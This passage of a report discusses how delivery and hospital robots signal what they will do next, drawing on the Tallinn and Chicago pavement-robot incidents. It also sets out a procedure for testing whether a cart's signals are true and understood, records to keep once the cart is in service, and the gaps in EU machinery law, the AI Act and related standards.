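### What pavement robots show

Even a live trial usually has one robot, a willing participant and a clear end. Delivery robots on pavements work without any of these.

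Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti filmed such robots for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024). Most people paid little or no attention to the robots. The robots got through partly because people made room for them, often without seeming to think about it. A robot's log would record these encounters as successes. Similarly, if the cart in the hospital never touches anyone, it may be signalling well, or nurses may have learned to press themselves against the wall to avoid it.

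On 26 October, a delivery robot run by Starship Technologies entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a catalogue of incidents, a bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Tallinn Transport said up to nine people were injured. Starship said the robot misread the light because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

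A "CROSSING" sign on the robot would have been true, and people could have understood it perfectly. The two figures in the acceptance test measure communication, and a robot can communicate well while doing something it shouldn't. A test of encounters between robots and pedestrians also wouldn't have counted the people hurt, because they were inside a bus. In a hospital, a porter might similarly jolt a patient by stopping a bed abruptly for the cart.

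A few weeks earlier, a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. The company said that several robots had all rerouted at once as they left their station for the day, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Each robot might have passed a test on its own. Robots that share dispatch software need to be tested together, including when the software sends all of them a new route at once.

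A robot may hit a person more than once. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports on a woman who says a delivery robot struck her repeatedly, and on a New Jersey man who plans to sue after a robot allegedly hit him while he was cycling. These are allegations, not findings. Trials normally stop at the first contact, so testers should use a padded dummy to find out what the robot does and signals next. A robot that bumps into someone, backs off and tries the same path again needs fixing, even if it clearly signals each attempt.

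### An acceptance procedure

The hospital could combine these tests as follows. The limits are examples, and it should set its own before any testing starts.

1. Define what makes each signal true. For the left arrow, the cart has to cross the middle of the corridor to the left within three seconds. If it stops instead, count that as a withdrawn signal and report it separately.
2. Fix the software version. If the manufacturer changes anything that affects signals or steering, start the count again.
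3. Measure truth on ordinary deliveries, spread over several weeks, doors and carts. Use a camera on the wall as well as the cart's log, because the log may show that the software switched on a lamp that had burnt out. Require a 95% upper limit of 1% both for false turn signals and for turns without a signal.
4. Stage the difficult cases: a bed in the doorway, a new destination in the middle of a turn, a lost network connection, a dark corridor, several carts at once. Any false signal here needs an explanation and a repair, whatever the overall rate.
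5. If the cart displays a written plan, edit the plan and change the scene to see whether the movement follows.
6. Measure understanding with people who have never seen the cart, while they walk and do something else. Stop the cart just after it signals and ask what it will do next. Use each person once, and include people who are deaf, have low vision or don't speak the local language.
7. Count dangerous misreadings separately. To show that fewer than 2% of people take the arrow to mean "go ahead", the tester needs about 150 people even if none of them makes that mistake.
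8. Multiply the two figures for each signal, and check that the result justifies using the signal at all.
9. Begin with a supervised period on one ward. Give staff and visitors an easy way to report a signal that surprised them, and ask nurses whether they have started keeping out of the cart's way.

Steps 3 and 6 are expensive for a single hospital. A manufacturer could do most of the truth testing once for all its customers, and each hospital could then check a smaller sample in its own corridors. Tests of whether people understand the signals are harder to share, because visitors, languages and lighting differ from one building to another.

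### What to record after approval

A cart approved after 300 clean runs could still have a fairly high mismatch rate, but deployment soon provides more runs. At 1,000 turns a week, the cart completes 3,000 in three weeks. If none of them has a mismatch and the turns are independent, the upper limit on the mismatch rate falls to 0.1%. This check requires the cart to record the data needed to detect mismatches.

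| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Software version and the number of the planned path | Links each signal to the plan behind it |
| Signal commanded, and a sensor reading of the lamp or loudspeaker | Separates software faults from broken hardware |
| Actual path and speed for ten seconds after the signal | Shows whether the signal was true |
| Positions of people nearby, without faces | Shows whether they stopped, stepped aside or walked into the cart's path |
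| Withdrawn signals, sudden stops and contacts | Reveals doors or times of day with unusual trouble |
| Commands from remote staff | Shows whether a person or the software was in control |

The cart should record uneventful trips too, because incident records alone don't show how often its signals are false. Five false signals in a month could be five in 50 turns or five in 5,000.

The Tallinn collision also shows why it matters who keeps the data. Tallinn Transport said the robot had left before the police arrived. Starship replied that its telemetry, the data the robot sends back to the company, showed someone or something had moved it to a safe spot beside the road, where it stayed for several minutes. Starship held the records in a dispute about its own robot. A hospital could avoid depending on the manufacturer's records by having the cart send a copy of its log to a server where the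 manufacturer can't edit it.

The legal minimum will be narrower. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's machinery law, will require a log of safety software versions and interventions for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" will also have to record the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. Both sets of records are only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, if the authority makes a reasoned request. These requirements give an injured visitor no right to see the records. If the manufacturer doesn't class the turn arrow as part of a safety system, the records may not include the arrow's history.

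### What European law requires people to be told

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the machinery regulation comes closest to a legal duty to signal intentions. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy so that the machines respond appropriately to people and clearly communicate their "planned actions", and the reasons for them, to operators.

The clause covers only "operators", which excludes the visitor. The annex defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A porter who pushes the stalled cart aside arguably qualifies, but the visitor is at most an "exposed person", meaning someone wholly or partly in the danger zone. The clause is part of a section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress.

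It is also unclear which robots the clause covers, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A cart that keeps learning on the ward would seem to qualify, and one with a conventional planner probably wouldn't. A vision-language-action model whose training ended before delivery might or might not qualify.

The clause requires planned actions to be comprehensible but doesn't mention truth. Other parts of the annex could fill that gap. Faults in a control system must not lead to hazardous situations, and a manufacturer's risk assessment has to consider readily predictable human behaviour. People are very likely to walk where an arrow indicates that it is safe. A false arrow could therefore breach the regulation, but an authority or a court would have to accept that reading. The "why" is harder still to cover, since a robot can give a comprehensible reason that had nothing to do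 with its action.

A machine must give a light or sound signal before it starts if the operator can't see whether anyone is in the danger zone and the controls can't prevent it from starting while someone is there. This is the one situation in which exposed persons get a warning, and they must then have time to get clear or prevent the start. The visitor needs a similar warning before the robot turns, but the rule covers only starting.

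The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) explains that self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions must undergo third-party assessment. This summary says the regulation applies from 14 January 2027, but a later correction changed the date to 20 January. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A turn arrow fits that definition fairly well, but a manufacturer might still call it a convenience, so the hospital should ask before buying whether it is classed as a safety function.

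Carts placed on the market before 20 January under the old machinery directive can stay on sale afterwards, so a hospital could buy one next spring that never had to meet section 1.1.6.

Pavement robots face a further regulatory gap. Under a recital to the European Union's machinery regulation, the regulation covers road vehicles that no other EU act covers, but not the risks from their travelling on public roads. The crossing in Tallinn was that kind of risk. The exception shouldn't affect the cart, because a hospital corridor isn't a public road.

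### The AI Act and the duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't require a robot to reveal what it will do.

The European Commission's nonbinding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover humanoid robots and cobots (robots that work alongside people), but exclude traditional industrial robots that operate in closed settings and aren't meant to interact with people. Interaction can be physical as well as verbal, so a cart that stops for a visitor might be covered even if it never speaks. Tones can support the transparency notice but aren't enough on their own.

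Providers needn't notify people that they are dealing with an AI when this is obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the example of a robot with visible mechanical parts. This exemption would probably cover a cart on wheels, but it would be harder to justify for a lifelike humanoid at a reception desk.

In July, the European Union changed the law again with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annexes. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI in machines to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should in principle need only one conformity assessment instead of two. The change did not affect section 1.1.6 or its January date.

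It is unclear whether Article 50 of the AI Act applies to robots. A Council announcement, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes machinery products as exempt from direct application of the Act, while the Commission's guidelines count robots as covered. This may depend on whether the AI in a particular robot is high-risk. A manufacturer can avoid the problem cheaply by putting a plain notice on the robot.

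| Rule | Who must be told | What they must be told | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery regulation, section 1.1.6 | Operators | What the machine is going to do and why | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery regulation, section 1.2.2 | Exposed persons, if no one can check the danger zone and nothing blocks the start | That the machine is about to start | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | People who interact directly with the system | That it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |

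None of the three entitles the visitor to know that the cart is about to turn left.

### Standards and vehicle lights

Voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. IEEE 7001, published by an engineers' association, sets out levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. A hospital could require a certain level in its purchase contract. The standard covers what information people can get, so the hospital would still have to test whether the information is true.

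The main safety standards divide robots by type. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots but not service robots that the public can reach. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things for people or carry people. The draft ISO 25785-1 is for industrial robots that must actively balance, including those with legs. A four-wheeled cart can easily act on a signal that it will stop if its plan changes. A humanoid that cuts its power in mid-step falls over, so it needs a safe way to stop before it can truthfully give the same signal.

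UN Regulation No. 48 governs which lamps a car carries, where they go and what colours they are. The engineering body SAE recommends turquoise marker lamps in J3134 to show that an automated system is driving. The yielding lights in the experiments had a different meaning, that the car would give way, and neither document requires a car to signal this.

Without waiting for any of this to change, a hospital can use its contract with the manufacturer to extend section 1.1.6 to everyone in the corridor, set limits for false and missing signals, and require a new test after each relevant update. The contract can also give the hospital the right to switch off any signal that fails and keep the cart out of public corridors until the manufacturer fixes the signal.
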